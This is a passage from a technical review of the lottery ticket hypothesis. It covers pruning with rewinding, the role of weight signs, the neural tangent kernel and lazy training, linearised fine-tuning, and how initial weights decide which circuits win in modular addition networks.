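| 160 epochs | 89.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

The subnetwork is less than a point behind the dense network after 78 epochs and more than two points behind after 160. At the better learning rate of 0.1, the dense network reaches 92.3%. After the longer training, the subnetwork still scores 4.5 points higher with its initial weights than with new random ones, so the initial weights matter at this learning rate, but they don't bring the subnetwork up to the level of a well-trained dense network.

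*Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* therefore proposes a stricter definition. A "jackpot" ticket has to come within half a point of the dense network at its best settings on CIFAR-10, or within 1.5 points on ImageNet. It also has to beat both new random weights at any learning rate and a smaller dense network with the same number of weights. A search through ResNets, VGG-16 and MobileNet on four datasets found no clear jackpot ticket, although MobileNet on CIFAR-10 came close. Most networks on the smaller datasets had what the paper calls secondary prize tickets, which match the dense network only at settings where the dense network performs below its best.

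The stricter definition is right for people hoping to save computation, because they gain little by matching a network they could easily improve. It is less clearly the right test of the original hypothesis, which compares the subnetwork with the dense network under the same training.

VGG-16 with warm-up is also a better case for the hypothesis than ResNet-20. Frankle and colleagues found that a subnetwork that kept 1.5% of its weights reached 93.2% accuracy when trained from their initial values, and 90.7% when trained from new random ones. The dense network reached 93.4% with the same warm-up and 93.7% at its best. The subnetwork is half a point below the dense network's best result, about the margin that the stricter definition allows.

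### Making training more stable instead of rewinding

If instability is the obstacle, making training more stable should work as well as rewinding. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) tried this with larger batches in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples, so the gradient depends less on which examples are in the batch.

They pruned ResNet-20 for 25 rounds at the usual learning rate of 0.1, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values after each round. The initial values worked no better than new random ones with the usual batches of 128 images, but they did work better with batches of 1,024 or 2,048, where the barrier between copies also disappeared. Batches of 512 were a borderline case in which ten epochs of warm-up helped.

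Maene and colleagues concluded that large networks can be reset all the way to initialisation. Their evidence is mostly from ResNet-20, which is about as small as LeNet, and from a convolutional network with 2.4 million weights. Repeating the experiment properly on ResNet-50 would have taken their two graphics cards more than 350 days, so they ran one limited test at a lower learning rate. The subnetwork's shortfall shrank only from 2.4 points to 2.0, while the dense network's accuracy fell much more, from 76.1% to 72.1%. This result is open to the same objection as the early ResNet-20 results. They also acknowledge that their large-batch subnetworks were less accurate than rewound ones.

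So full rewinding on ImageNet remains a plausible extrapolation. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that ResNet-20's failure at a learning rate of 0.1 depended on how it was trained and was not a fixed property of the network.

### Returning to the same solution

Stability matters because iterative magnitude pruning derives the mask from one particular trained network. If the next round of training reaches a quite different solution, there is no reason to expect a mask based on the old one to suit it.

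*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) tested whether tickets return to the pruned solution. The experiments trained networks with the same mask, some from the ticket's initial weights and some from new random weights, with five random seeds each. After training, the tickets were consistently connected to the pruned solution by a line of low loss, and they computed very similar functions. The networks trained from new random weights were separated from the pruned solution by a loss barrier. The tickets did not have better gradients at the start or early in training, so better early gradients do not explain why their initial weights are good.

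Ending up near the old solution could still be a side effect of whatever makes tickets work. Maene and colleagues therefore blocked the return. They added a penalty to the loss,

J = λ · average of cos²(θ, θᵣ) over all earlier solutions θᵣ,

where the cosine compares the surviving weights of the current network with the same weights in an earlier solution. With λ = 2, this pushed each round of training towards a solution at right angles to all the previous ones. The advantage of the initial weights then vanished, and the subnetworks did about as well as ones with new random weights. The penalty hardly affected the networks that had new random weights anyway, so it was not simply making training harder.

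An earlier version of the penalty applied only to the most recent solution. Training returned instead to the solution before that, and the tickets still trained well. Maene and colleagues also reversed the sign of the penalty, to pull unstable training towards its earlier solutions. This restored some of the tickets' advantage, but less than rewinding does.

These experiments change what winning the initialisation lottery means. A ticket's initial weights are good for its particular mask because training from them leads back to the solution that produced the mask, which a dense network had to find first. Maene and colleagues point out that this applies to tickets found by iterative magnitude pruning, and that other methods might find a different kind.

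### The slice of weight space that a mask leaves open

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same process geometrically. A network's D weights are a point in D-dimensional space. A mask that keeps a tenth of them confines training to a flat slice with D/10 dimensions, where the deleted weights are zero. In the four-weight example, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) leaves a plane with the coordinates w₁ and w₄. The perfect solutions on this plane are the pairs of positive weights whose product is 1. The mask (0, 1, 1, 0) cuts off the output, so the plane it leaves contains no perfect solutions.

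So a mask is useful because it specifies which slice to search. Paul and colleagues found that a round of pruning succeeds when the new slice passes through the region of low error around the previous solution. At the higher levels of pruning, there was no barrier on the straight line between each matching solution and the next. When pruning went too far, the subnetwork stopped matching and a barrier appeared. This held for ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

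Training from the starting weights still has to end in that region. Paul and colleagues moved the starting weights as far as one round of pruning does, and found that training still ended in the same region if it started from a late enough rewinding point, but not if it started from initialisation or too early a point. With suitable rewinding, iterative pruning could delete about 90% of ResNet-50's weights without reducing its ImageNet accuracy.

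The geometry also explains why pruning has to be gradual. Deleting weights moves the trained network to the nearest point in the new slice. If the region of low error is narrow, deleting too many weights at once leaves a slice too far away to intersect it. The flatter the region, the more weights can be deleted in one round. Retraining then produces a new set of small weights to delete in the next round.

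Over many rounds, however, the solutions stay only approximately in the same valley. On ImageNet, there was no barrier between consecutive matching solutions, but there was one between the first and the last. Maene and colleagues found barriers even between consecutive solutions of ResNet-20 at very light and very heavy pruning, although these solutions were still much more alike than solutions trained from new random weights.

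### The importance of signs

Knowing the slice isn't enough, because the same mask fails with new random weights. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues had found that new random values work if each weight keeps its original sign. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, gave a theoretical reason for this in about the simplest network possible:

f(x) = a · ReLU(wx)

The task is to return x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so a and w should both be positive with a product of 1. Suppose that a and w start with the same magnitude and random signs, and that training takes very small steps. Gadhikar and Burkholz proved that training succeeds if both start positive and fails for the other three sign combinations.

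If w starts negative, the neuron is active only for negative inputs. The correct output for those is zero, so training can only shrink the output, and no example pushes w above zero. If w is positive and a is negative, the output has the wrong sign for positive inputs. Training shrinks both weights, and because their magnitudes stay equal, they reach zero together, where the gradients vanish and training stops.

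Now suppose the neuron has ten inputs, of which only the first matters. Whether the neuron is active depends on all ten, so it responds to many examples with a positive first input even if w₁ is negative. As long as a is positive, training on those examples can push w₁ above zero, and pruning then removes the nine useless inputs.

The original method then resets w₁ to its initial value, which undoes the correction. The pruned neuron can no longer repeat the correction because its other inputs are gone. Resetting fails for three of the four combinations of signs, while keeping the trained weights fails only for the two in which a is negative.

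This toy case suggests that large networks correct many signs early in training, while they are still dense and have the extra weights that make this possible. Rewinding to a later iteration would preserve those corrections.

Experiments with larger networks fit this account. Gadhikar and Burkholz compared weight rewinding with learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights after each round of pruning and resets only the learning rate schedule. Learning rate rewinding was more accurate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the signs of its weights settled in the early rounds. On the two CIFAR datasets, weight rewinding did equally well when it used the final mask and signs from learning rate rewinding, even though it still reset all the magnitudes.

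In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They used three methods that rely on dense training or dense gradients to find a network with 10% of the original weights. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse training, RiGL regularly swaps some connections for others with large gradients, and STR learns a threshold below which weights become zero. They then trained the network defined by each method's final mask from the start, with various initial weights.

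| Initial weights used with the final mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original method's result) | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Final signs, random magnitudes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random magnitudes | 74.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Final magnitudes, random signs | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |

The right signs recover the full accuracy, and the right magnitudes add almost nothing. Most of the useful signs are in place by epoch 10, though less so for STR. A learned mask helps very little without the signs. A random mask with the same number of weights in every layer reached 71.6% from random weights, about the same as the learned masks without their signs.

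Another of their measurements is awkward for the original hypothesis. About half of the surviving weights ended up with a different sign from the one they had at initialisation, which is what one would expect if the initial signs were unrelated to the final ones. For these masks, then, the initial draw of ResNet-50 had not been lucky in the respect that matters most. (The three methods had no reason to favour masks that suited the initial weights, because they never reset anything. A mask chosen for that purpose might do better.)

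### Finding masks without training the dense network

If a good mask could be found from the untrained network, sparse networks could be trained with less computation from the start. The early methods scored each initial weight using gradients from a small amount of data. SNIP estimates how much deleting a weight would change the loss. *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (2020) argues that SNIP considers each weight in isolation, so it may cut connections that others depend on. The paper introduces GraSP, which is designed to keep the gradients large after pruning. A third method, SynFlow, is designed to preserve the strength of the paths through the network.

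In a later paper, Frankle and colleagues tested these methods by shuffling each mask at random within every layer. The networks trained just as well for every method. The methods had apparently found good proportions of weights to keep in each layer, but not which weights to keep.

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, blame the scoring of weights one at a time. Their method freezes the weights and jointly learns a probability of keeping each one. It resembles the searches for untrained subnetworks, but its best version looks for a subnetwork whose outputs resemble those of the dense network it came from, rather than one that already gives correct answers. They then train the subnetwork as usual.

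The table gives their results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with about 4,000 weights (1.44%) left. The computation includes the search and the final training.

| Method | Test accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 80.9% | 3,058 epochs |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 80.3% | 320 epochs |
| Concrete Ticket Search, quick version | 79.0% | 180 epochs |
| SynFlow | 70.2% | 161 epochs |
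| SNIP | 67.7% | 160 epochs |
| GraSP | 62.6% | 160 epochs |

The full version of Concrete Ticket Search comes within one percentage point of iterative pruning's accuracy with about a tenth of the computation, and the quick version comes within two points with about 6%. When only 0.7% of the weights remain, the full version is more accurate than iterative pruning (74.0% against 68.3%), and the search takes 8 minutes instead of 95. Its masks also pass the shuffling test.

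But these aren't winning tickets in the original sense, because the search starts from weights that have already had 3,000 iterations (7.5 epochs) of dense training. At this level of pruning, every method is also more than ten points below the dense network, so the table compares ways of making very small networks, none of which match the dense one. Arora and Teuscher say their method's advantage over rewinding is clearest at such extreme levels.

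Gadhikar and colleagues took the mask as given and tried to make the signs easier to learn. Their method, Sign-In, replaces every weight with a product of two trainable numbers and regularly rebalances the two. In the one-neuron network, the weight a can then change faster than w, so if a starts negative, it can cross zero before both weights vanish. On ImageNet, Sign-In raised the accuracy of a randomly masked ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights from 71.6% to 72.2%, which closes only about a fifth of the gap to AC/DC.

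They also proved that rewriting the weights in this way cannot make the one-neuron network train successfully when w starts negative. To become positive, w has to pass through zero, where the neuron outputs nothing and has no gradient, however smoothly one rewrites the weights. Adding extra inputs can make training succeed, as long as a is positive. The proof covers only a single neuron, but it gives a concrete example of how temporary extra weights can help a sparse network train when it could not do so alone.

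In the most recent work, researchers keep some dense training but try to reduce it. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) tracked when the surviving weights of an AC/DC network last changed sign. Most had reached their final sign by the end of the initial dense phase, and most of the later sign changes happened in the other dense phases. Deleted weights often received large gradients when they were restored, and some grew enough to be kept in the next mask.

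Nittala and colleagues therefore kept the initial dense phase but replaced the later ones with phases that restore only the deleted weights with the largest gradients. This matched AC/DC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with much less computation.

### How much of the original claim survives

The original hypothesis holds up well in the small networks where it began. In LeNet and the small convolutional networks, very sparse subnetworks match the dense network when trained from their initial weights, but do worse when trained from new random ones. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) examines one such case, in a network small enough that its features can be read from patterns in its weights. Keeping a quarter of the initial weights in one layer made many of these patterns appear before any further training and gave an accuracy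 of 85.6%. Training the surviving weights added more patterns and raised the accuracy to 96.3%. Many of the places the mask selected started far from their final patterns, but training could turn them into good ones.

For deeper networks on CIFAR-10, the claim depends on training with a low learning rate or warmup, which lowers accuracy slightly for VGG-16 and by about two points for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, nobody in this line of work has found a subnetwork that matches a well-trained ResNet-50 when trained from its initial weights. The claim does hold there if the weights are rewound to a point early in training instead, but much of what makes those subnetworks trainable, including many of their weights' signs, comes from the first few epochs of dense training.

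These failed searches do not prove that ResNet-50 has no winning ticket, and the theorems on untrained subnetworks don't show whether it has one. Copying a ResNet-50 pruned to a tenth of its weights, about 2.5 million, would take about 210 million random weights at the earlier rough rate of 84 per target weight. That is eight times as many as the full ResNet-50 has. If the ticket's weights can be trained, the starting network should need far fewer, but no one has worked out how many.

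Efforts to put the idea into practice have mostly stalled. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that the hypothesis is probably true, but that finding tickets before training has not become a usable method and current hardware may gain little from zero weights scattered through a network. It quotes Jonathan Frankle himself, who said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research lottery tickets.

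## The version in which training stays close to initialisation

After rejecting ready-made detectors, Wentworth proposed the tangent-space version, in which the tickets are the functions that the network can reach through small changes to its initial weights:

F(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x; θ₀)

Training chooses only Δθ. If the training examples are inputs xₙ with correct outputs yₙ, fitting them means solving

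yₙ = f(xₙ; θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(xₙ; θ₀) for every n.

These are linear equations, one for each example, with one unknown for each weight.

The simplest case is a network with one weight, f(x) = θ²x, that starts from θ₀ = 1. Its derivative with respect to θ is 2θx, so the linear approximation is F(x) = (1 + 2Δθ)x.

| Target slope | Exact change in θ | Change from the linear equation | Real slope after the linear change |
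|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 25 |

The linear solution is almost right for the nearby target, but it is twice as large as it should be for the distant one, and the real network would overshoot badly.

The hypothesis doesn't imply that training could take a single gradient step. A commenter objected that the initial gradient mostly reflects the most common kinds of examples, so it cannot point to a solution that also handles rare ones. Wentworth replied that gradient descent needs many steps even to solve linear equations. His argument only requires the total change to be close to a solution of those equations.

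A more serious problem is that a network with more weights than examples can usually solve the equations for any labels, including random ones, much as a large enough network has a mask for any small target. Calling each solution a ticket adds little unless something determines which one training reaches.

### The neural tangent kernel

The theory behind the proposal does determine this, at least for extremely wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined a measure of how strongly two inputs are linked in training:

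K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f/∂θₚ(x) · ∂f/∂θₚ(x′), summed over all weights θₚ.

A small training step on the example x′ changes the output for x in proportion to K(x, x′). If K stays constant, the trained network's output for a new input x is its initial output plus a weighted sum of K(x, xₙ) over the training examples. One can then calculate the result of training without adjusting the network's weights. Statisticians had long used predictors of this form, called kernel methods.

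In the one-weight network, K(x, x′) = 4θ²xx′, which starts at 4xx′. Training to a slope of 1.21 raises it modestly, to 4.84xx′. Training to a slope of 9 raises it to 36xx′, so the initial kernel is no longer a good approximation.

Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Their networks are fully connected, with weights drawn from a normal distribution of variance 1, and each layer divides its weighted sums by √n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer below. The proof assumes that training moves the weights continuously, in infinitely small steps, and that the activation function is smooth. ReLU isn't smooth, but Jacot and colleagues didn't think the result depended on smoothness.

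*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) adds SGD to the list of assumptions, but language models are usually trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) derives a different kernel for the early stage of Adam, but cites a result that no kernel describes the later stages when batches are large.

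Another theorem by Jacot and colleagues fits poorly with the lottery analogy. In the same limit, the initial kernel depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the weights, but not on the particular draw. The initial output is still random, but training can make the same set of changes to it whatever the draw, so no draw is much luckier than another.

### How scaling decides whether the weights move

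Width makes the weights move less because many small changes can add up to a large one. To see this, take m copies of the one-weight network, each starting from θᵢ = 1, and subtract the initial output:

f(x) = c · Σ(θᵢ² − 1)x

The slope starts at 0 and the target is 8, the same change as from 1 to 9. The result depends on how the multiplier c shrinks as m grows.

| Copies (m) | Change in each weight, c = 1/√m | Linear solution, c = 1/√m | Change in each weight, c = 1/m | Linear solution, c = 1/m |
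|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 2 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 2 | 4 |

With 1/√m scaling, the weights of a wide enough network barely change during training, and the linear approximation becomes accurate. Researchers call this lazy training. They use the term rich training, or feature learning, for what happens with 1/m scaling, where every weight has to triple however wide the network is.

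Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a general condition for laziness when the loss is the squared error:

κ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature) / (gradient)² ≪ 1

Here the gradient and curvature are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In the one-weight network, κ is 0.105 for the target of 1.21 and 4 for the target of 9. With 10,000 copies, κ for the target of 9 falls to 0.04 under the 1/√m scaling and stays at 4 under 1/m. Almost any model, not just a large network, becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

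Chizat and colleagues also tested how lazy training affects learning. They generated data from a small network with three hidden neurons and trained a larger one to imitate it. When the larger network started with small weights, its neurons aligned with the original three. When it started with large weights, it fitted the training data while its weights hardly moved, but it did worse on new data. Widening the network under the 1/√m scaling also gave poor results, while under 1/m the test error stayed close to zero.

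Networks with the usual random initialisation become lazy as the width of every layer grows without limit, provided the other settings stay suitable. But real networks have finite width. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes the regime of an infinitely wide network to the relationship between initialisation scale, learning rate and width, and notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the scale of the initial weights in different layers produces a continuum between lazy and non-lazy training.

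### SGD as random sampling

Wentworth also relied on *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) for his claim that SGD picks one of the many solutions more or less at random. The paper compares SGD with a much cruder way of learning, which draws all the weights at random and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. A function's Bayesian posterior probability is the probability that a network kept in this way computes that function.

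Nobody could run this procedure directly, because almost no random network would pass. Mingard and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks. For SGD, they used an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits after training on 10,000 images. They identified the function each trained network had learned by its answers on 100 test images, which allow about 10³⁰ different functions.

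They trained the network with SGD a million times and took a million samples from the Gaussian process. The 913 functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the samples, and a few dozen functions made up 90% of each. Average test error was also similar, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the samples. Agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for convolutional networks, other training methods and a set of film reviews.

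This is good evidence that the architecture heavily favours some functions before training begins, but much weaker evidence for the tangent-space version. Sampling ranges over all possible weights, not just those near one initial draw, so the agreement could hold even if SGD moved the weights a long way. Mingard and colleagues tested the tangent kernel separately. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, even with ten million samples, although its average error of 1.69% was close to the others.

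The agreement also depends on the data. When Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels, only 24.3% of SGD runs found a function that the Gaussian process also found. SGD's error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. They suggest that SGD resembles random sampling only when a few functions are overwhelmingly more probable than the rest, which is not the case when the labelling has many exceptions.

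### Linearised networks against trained ones

A commenter proposed testing Wentworth's version by finding the best function in the tangent space and checking whether it does as well as the trained network. Wentworth replied that people had done this, mostly on problems that weren't very hard, and that kernels generally did worse "but not by a lot".

On CIFAR-10, the gap is large. Chizat and colleagues multiplied the outputs of two widened image networks by 10 million, which made them train almost exactly like their linear approximations. They compared these scaled networks with the same networks trained normally and with published results for other methods that learn no features.

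| Method | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained normally | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, trained normally | 89.7% |
| Random features | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | 82.3% |
| Linearised network with a special architecture | 77.4% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 56.7% |

The last two rows probably make the tangent space look worse than it is. The linearised networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training images correctly, so gradient descent had failed to solve the equations. Chizat and colleagues put this down to poor conditioning, which means that some combinations of weights affect the output so little that training along them takes extremely long. The special architecture avoids this problem and still falls more than 12 points short of the normal networks. (It also trained without the flipped and cropped images that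 usually help.)

Frankle and colleagues had a different purpose when they looked for error barriers between trained copies of the same network, but their results also test the tangent-space version. A linearised network can't have such a barrier in its loss, because its output is linear in the weights and the standard losses are convex in the output. The loss halfway between two solutions is therefore at most the average of their losses.

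All of their networks except LeNet had large barriers when the copies started from θ₀, so those networks must have left the region where the linear approximation around θ₀ holds. Mingard and colleagues got their clearest results with a network and data very similar to LeNet and handwritten digits. So the tangent-space version may be roughly right for small, easy problems, which are the kind used in the early experiments that supported it.

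### Learning new features

Wentworth concedes that this version "definitely can't explain feature learning", because the functions that individual neurons compute stay the same throughout training. In the example with 10,000 copies, each weight changes by about 4%, and in the infinite limit it doesn't change at all, so neurons keep responding to the same inputs. A linearised network would therefore leave feature learning unexplained even if it matched the accuracy of a trained one.

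Neurons in real networks change during training. In the network of Le and colleagues, good face and cat detectors appeared only with training. Engineers also routinely pretrain a network on one task, replace its final layer and train it on another. In a fully lazy network, the hidden neurons would be almost as random after pretraining as before, so the new final layer would gain very little from their pretraining.

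*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion that lazy networks learn no features. Under its definition, features can change during lazy training and capture correlations between data points. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that, although each hidden neuron changes less as the layer grows, the collective change remains significant. It is therefore too strong to say that lazy networks learn nothing in their hidden layers. But neither point allows for a neuron or small circuit that starts out unrelated to dogs and ends up detecting them, which the tangent-space version would need to explain.

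Researchers working on large language models have been deliberately moving away from lazy training. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, and the designer can multiply that output by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, analysed the effect of α in a toy block that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. When both weights change, the change in the block's output has a linear part and a part that comes from the product of the two weight changes. The ratio of the second part to the first scales as L^(α−1). With α = ½, the ratio in a 64-layer network is an eighth of what it would be with a single layer, so the blocks become closer to linear, and therefore lazier, as depth increases. With α = 1, the ratio doesn't depend on depth.

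Dey and colleagues then trained language models with 1.5 billion non-embedding weights. Compared with an earlier scaling method designed for feature learning in wide networks, α = 1 saved 11.8% of the computation at 32 layers and 34.4% at 179 layers. Setting α = ½ used about 20% more computation than the earlier method. This suggests that laziness hurts pretraining, but the evidence is indirect. Dey and colleagues measured laziness only in the toy model, and they attribute the savings to learning rates and other settings that stay well tuned as depth changes.

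Smaller experiments measure the kernel more directly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only does well on new data much later. It finds that the network's internal representations are already changing before the late improvement begins, contrary to one theory that training is lazy until then. It also cites earlier work in which the tangent kernel changed substantially during this stage. These results and the barriers in image networks make it unlikely that large models stay in the tangent space of their random initial weights.

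### Fine-tuning around pretrained weights

The linear approximation is much more accurate for short fine-tuning. The formula is the same, except that θ₀ is now the pretrained weights. Any tickets in the tangent space then come from pretraining, so success in fine-tuning doesn't show that a random network had them.

Fine-tuning should be lazier because κ, in the condition for laziness, is proportional to the distance between the initial output and the target. A pretrained network that can already nearly do the task starts close to its target, like the one-weight network with a target of 1.21. Malladi and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks. They assumed that, as width grows, the pretrained network becomes good enough to solve the new task perfectly once a suitable prompt turns the task into a fill-in-the-blank question.

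They tested the idea on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks and either 16 or 64 examples per class. The table gives accuracies for some of the tasks with 64 examples per class.

| Task | Fine-tuned with SGD | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
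| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel came close to fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of them fine-tuning behaved roughly like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to badly fitting prompts, such as the TREC prompt, which was just a colon. Their standard for linear behaviour was fairly loose, because the linear approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

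Fine-tuning that isn't lazy by itself can often be made so with little loss of accuracy. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each chosen weight matrix. They added a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the pretrained weights. On SST-2, a moderate penalty cut the distance from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy hardly changed (91.2% against 91.6%). A penalty five times as strong lowered accuracy to 89.3%. Good solutions therefore exist close to the pretrained weights. However, the moderate penalty brought the model's predictions only somewhat closer to those of its linear approximation.

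The most recent evidence comes from reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear approximation around the pretrained model often describes the trained model well, and that its internal features hardly change. In the paper's experiments, training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on those the model could already handle. Hard problems did more to extend its abilities, but long training on them could make it forget easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that longer training can gradually take a model out of the lazy regime, so the approximation may fail where fine-tuning adds the most.

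Fine-tuning can also learn features that pretraining did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a small pretrained network can acquire a neuron for a new feature while keeping the old ones intact. The number of fine-tuning examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of the network's inputs. Learning the same network from scratch takes more examples the more features there are, so pretraining helps in this setting even though fine-tuning must still learn the missing feature.

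## How initial weights decide which circuit wins in small models

Pruning experiments cannot settle the selection conjecture, because a subnetwork that trains well alone is not necessarily the part that the dense network used. A direct test requires finding the circuit in a trained dense network, tracing it back to the initial weights and checking whether anything in those weights predicted it.

Researchers can trace how initial weights affect which circuit wins in small tasks whose solutions they can read directly from the weights. They can't do this for a whole language model, because most of its circuits are still unknown. Three studies from 2026 examine clock arithmetic, Boolean formulae and copying from earlier text. In all three, the initial weights influence which circuit wins, but a large starting value is often a poor predictor of the winner.

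### Frequencies competing inside a neuron

In modular addition, sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With p = 23, the numbers run from 0 to 22, and 20 + 5 gives 2. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network with 512 hidden neurons to do this. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each possible input number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer.

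Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, which complete 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 cycles over the length of the list. Each wave has a magnitude (its height) and a phase (where its peaks fall). A random list contains all 11 frequencies in roughly similar amounts. After training, each neuron has kept just one:

input weight for number j = α · cos(2πkj/p + φ)

output weight for answer j = β · cos(2πkj/p + ψ)

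Here k is the neuron's frequency, α and β are the magnitudes, and φ and ψ are the phases. In the trained network ψ is always twice φ.

To see why, suppose the neuron squares its total instead of applying ReLU. It adds the input weights for the two numbers x and y, and squaring the result produces a wave that depends on x + y and has phase 2φ. If the output weights also have phase 2φ, the neuron's contribution to the answer peaks at x + y, the correct answer. It also contains terms that favour wrong answers, but these differ between neurons with different phases and frequencies, so they mostly cancel over the whole network. This leaves a peak at the right answer and smaller ones, half as high, at 2x and 2y.

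The competition happens early in training. Let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment of a frequency in one neuron. He and colleagues showed that, if the initial weights are small and the neurons square their totals, each frequency grows according to

dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

while D moves steadily towards zero. No other frequency and no other neuron appears in these equations. The 11 frequencies in a neuron are in a race, but at this stage none of them gets in another's way.

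Small leads become large because the right-hand sides multiply two magnitudes. For a frequency with D = 0 and α² = 2β², a relation that the equations preserve, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2β² when time is measured in units of 1/p. Its solution is β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2β₀t). The table shows two frequencies in the same neuron that start at 0.012 and 0.010.

| Time | Larger frequency | Smaller frequency | Ratio |
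|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 1.4 |
| 35 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 6.0 |
| 41 | 0.75 | 0.056 | 13.5 |

A 20% lead grows to more than a factor of 13, and most of this happens right at the end. If each frequency had grown at a rate proportional to its size, as money does at compound interest, the ratio would have stayed at 1.2. (The formula goes to infinity just before t = 42. Real training departs from it earlier, because the equations hold only while the weights are small and the network still gives every answer about the same probability.)

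The initial misalignment D matters as well as the initial magnitude. If the larger frequency starts with D at a third of a full turn, cos D is −½, so its magnitudes shrink until its phases have come closer together. Meanwhile, the smaller, aligned frequency overtakes it. He and colleagues simulated many combinations of starting values and found that a large magnitude and a small misalignment both help a frequency win. Their theorem covers only the case in which all the frequencies start with the same magnitude. In that case, the frequency with the smallest misalignment wins with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows.

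The theory's squaring network differs from the one actually trained, which used ReLU and ordinary initial weights. The paper defends this substitution by changing the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the absolute value or the square replaced ReLU, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with the cube. So the trained solution relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative summed inputs alike, which squaring also has. Squaring works poorly for actual training, however, because a few neurons with favorable phases outgrow the others and dominate the output. ReLU prevents this.

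Each neuron's random initialization contains all 11 frequencies, so one of them always wins. With 512 neurons, each frequency wins about 46 neurons on average, and the trained network ends up with all 11 frequencies. A new random initialization would change which neurons get which frequencies, but the network would be just as good at addition.

### Changing a frequency before training

The starting weights could correlate with which circuit wins without causing it to win. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested for causation by changing the starting weights.

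They also used modular addition, but in their network all the later layers share an embedding with 128 values per number. Each frequency in the embedding corresponds to a circle. When projected onto the right plane, the embeddings lie around the circle like the numbers on a clock face, though consecutive numbers may be several places apart. A random embedding contains faint traces of every circle. Training strengthens three to five of them and shrinks the rest almost to nothing, so this time most frequencies disappear from the whole network.

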